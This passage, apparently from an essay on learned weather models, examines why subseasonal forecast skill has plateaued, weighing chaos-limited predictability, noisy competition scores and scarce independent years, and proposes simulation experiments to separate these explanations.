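Learned models may have stopped improving because there is little left to predict. The IFS and AIFS-SUBS work in very different ways but reach almost the same skill, as expected if both were close to a limit set by chaos. In that case, neither more data nor better checks would help, and the slow progress at this range would not be evidence against either explanation of AI progress.

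Correcting the forecasts showed that both AIFS-SUBS and the IFS had room to improve. When Guan and colleagues applied their correction to AIFS-SUBS forecasts for 2025, the average RPSS doubled from about 0.03. For the IFS, they compared their method with the correction that weather services normally apply, using the same raw forecasts from 2016 to 2024. Their method gave temperature skill 26 to 37% higher and pressure skill 16 to 32% higher. Rainfall skill was consistently positive with their method and almost zero with the standard correction.

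The limit on forecast skill also changes with slow influences such as the El Niño–La Niña cycle. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (August 2026) reported particularly strong skill during the current phase of that cycle and during recent heatwaves. A model entered in such a season can score well without being better than earlier models.

Low predictability probably explains much of why even the best scores are around 0.1, but not why a hundred lines of code improved on one of the world's leading forecasting systems.

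### Noisy scores

The check itself may also be poor. Wei's conditions for easy checking include low noise, and a season of weekly scores may be too noisy to separate a good model from a lucky one. Fahamu, a team from a climate centre in Kenya, ran an open ECMWF model designed for forecasts of up to about two weeks. ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) lists the team's week-three temperature scores for ten weeks of autumn 2025. They ranged from −0.19 to 0.08, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. With that spread, a 13-week average has a standard error of about 0.025, nearly as large as Lu's winter lead over the IFS for temperature.

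Two models forecasting the same weeks are scored against the same weather, so the gap between their scores varies less than either score. A season is still too short to establish a small lead. If the weekly gap typically differs from its average by 0.04 (an invented but plausible figure), the formula used earlier for live forecasts gives 16 independent weeks to establish a lead of 0.02, but a season has only 13.

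Luck also helps decide which model ranks first. If 18 equally good models entered, the top one would on average score about 1.8 standard errors above their shared expected score. A change of leader between seasons is therefore weak evidence that the new leader has a better method. The evidence for MicroDuet is stronger, because it won two seasons and its corrections had already worked on nine years of past forecasts.

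The scores also appear to have done little so far to improve the models that receive them. The August analysis found that most of the increase in models beating climatology came from new entries, while the number of established models with positive scores stayed fairly stable. ECMWF had earlier credited the increase to model development, while noting that three regular entries had stable scores during the autumn of 2025. In March 2026 Talib and colleagues also suggested that teams were refining their systems. The August finding counts somewhat against the checking explanation, because the established teams had received public scores every week. But the number of models with positive scores is a crude measure of improvement, because it misses any gains in a model that was already above zero. Teams also had to keep a model unchanged during a season to qualify for the rankings.

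Developers could reduce the noise by testing on more past years, but a fully learned model would lose those years from its training. The shortage of independent years therefore leaves too few examples for training and too few reliable checks. More computing allows larger ensembles, which remove some random error from a forecast, but the test can still include only the El Niños that have occurred.

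### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could separate these possibilities with a long climate simulation, which would give them as many training and test years as they needed. They could train the same network on 40, 400 and 4,000 simulated years and test each version on thousands of other years, so that luck hardly affected the scores. If skill kept rising with the number of training years, the shortage of cases would be the main obstacle.

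The researchers could estimate how much skill is possible by treating one member of the simulator's ensemble as the real weather and scoring the other members against it. All the members follow the same equations, so they differ only because of chaos. If the network trained on 40 years came close to that score, low predictability would be the better explanation. The result would apply only to the simulated atmosphere, and the real one may be more or less predictable.

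A different comparison would test the effect of noisy scores. Several groups of developers could receive the same 40 years of training data, but each group would choose between model designs using either one, five or 100 years of test data. If the groups with longer tests produced clearly better models, poor checking would be holding the field back even with the same training data.

Another way to test the scoring would be to change what a network learns to predict. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue that ordinary training wastes effort on details that nobody can forecast weeks ahead. They trained a network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 to predict a compressed description of each future week. The network learns to build this description from whatever carries over from one week to the next. Separate small networks then turned the description into temperature, rain and pressure.

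Dong and Mengaldo compared the new model with ECMWF's 101-member ensemble on 102 forecasts from December 2023 to November 2025, scoring each by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal. For temperature, ECMWF scored higher at week three, 0.35 to 0.29, but the new model scored significantly higher at week six, 0.23 to 0.18. At week six the two were about level for pressure, and ECMWF was still slightly ahead for rain. The new model trains and runs on a single graphics processor.

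The result suggests that a better training target can produce better forecasts from the same archive, but the paper does not isolate the target's effect. To do that, Dong and Mengaldo would need to train the same network on the same years to predict the full weather maps, then compare the two versions at weeks five and six. The 102 test dates also fall within two years, so they sample very few El Niño or La Niña events.
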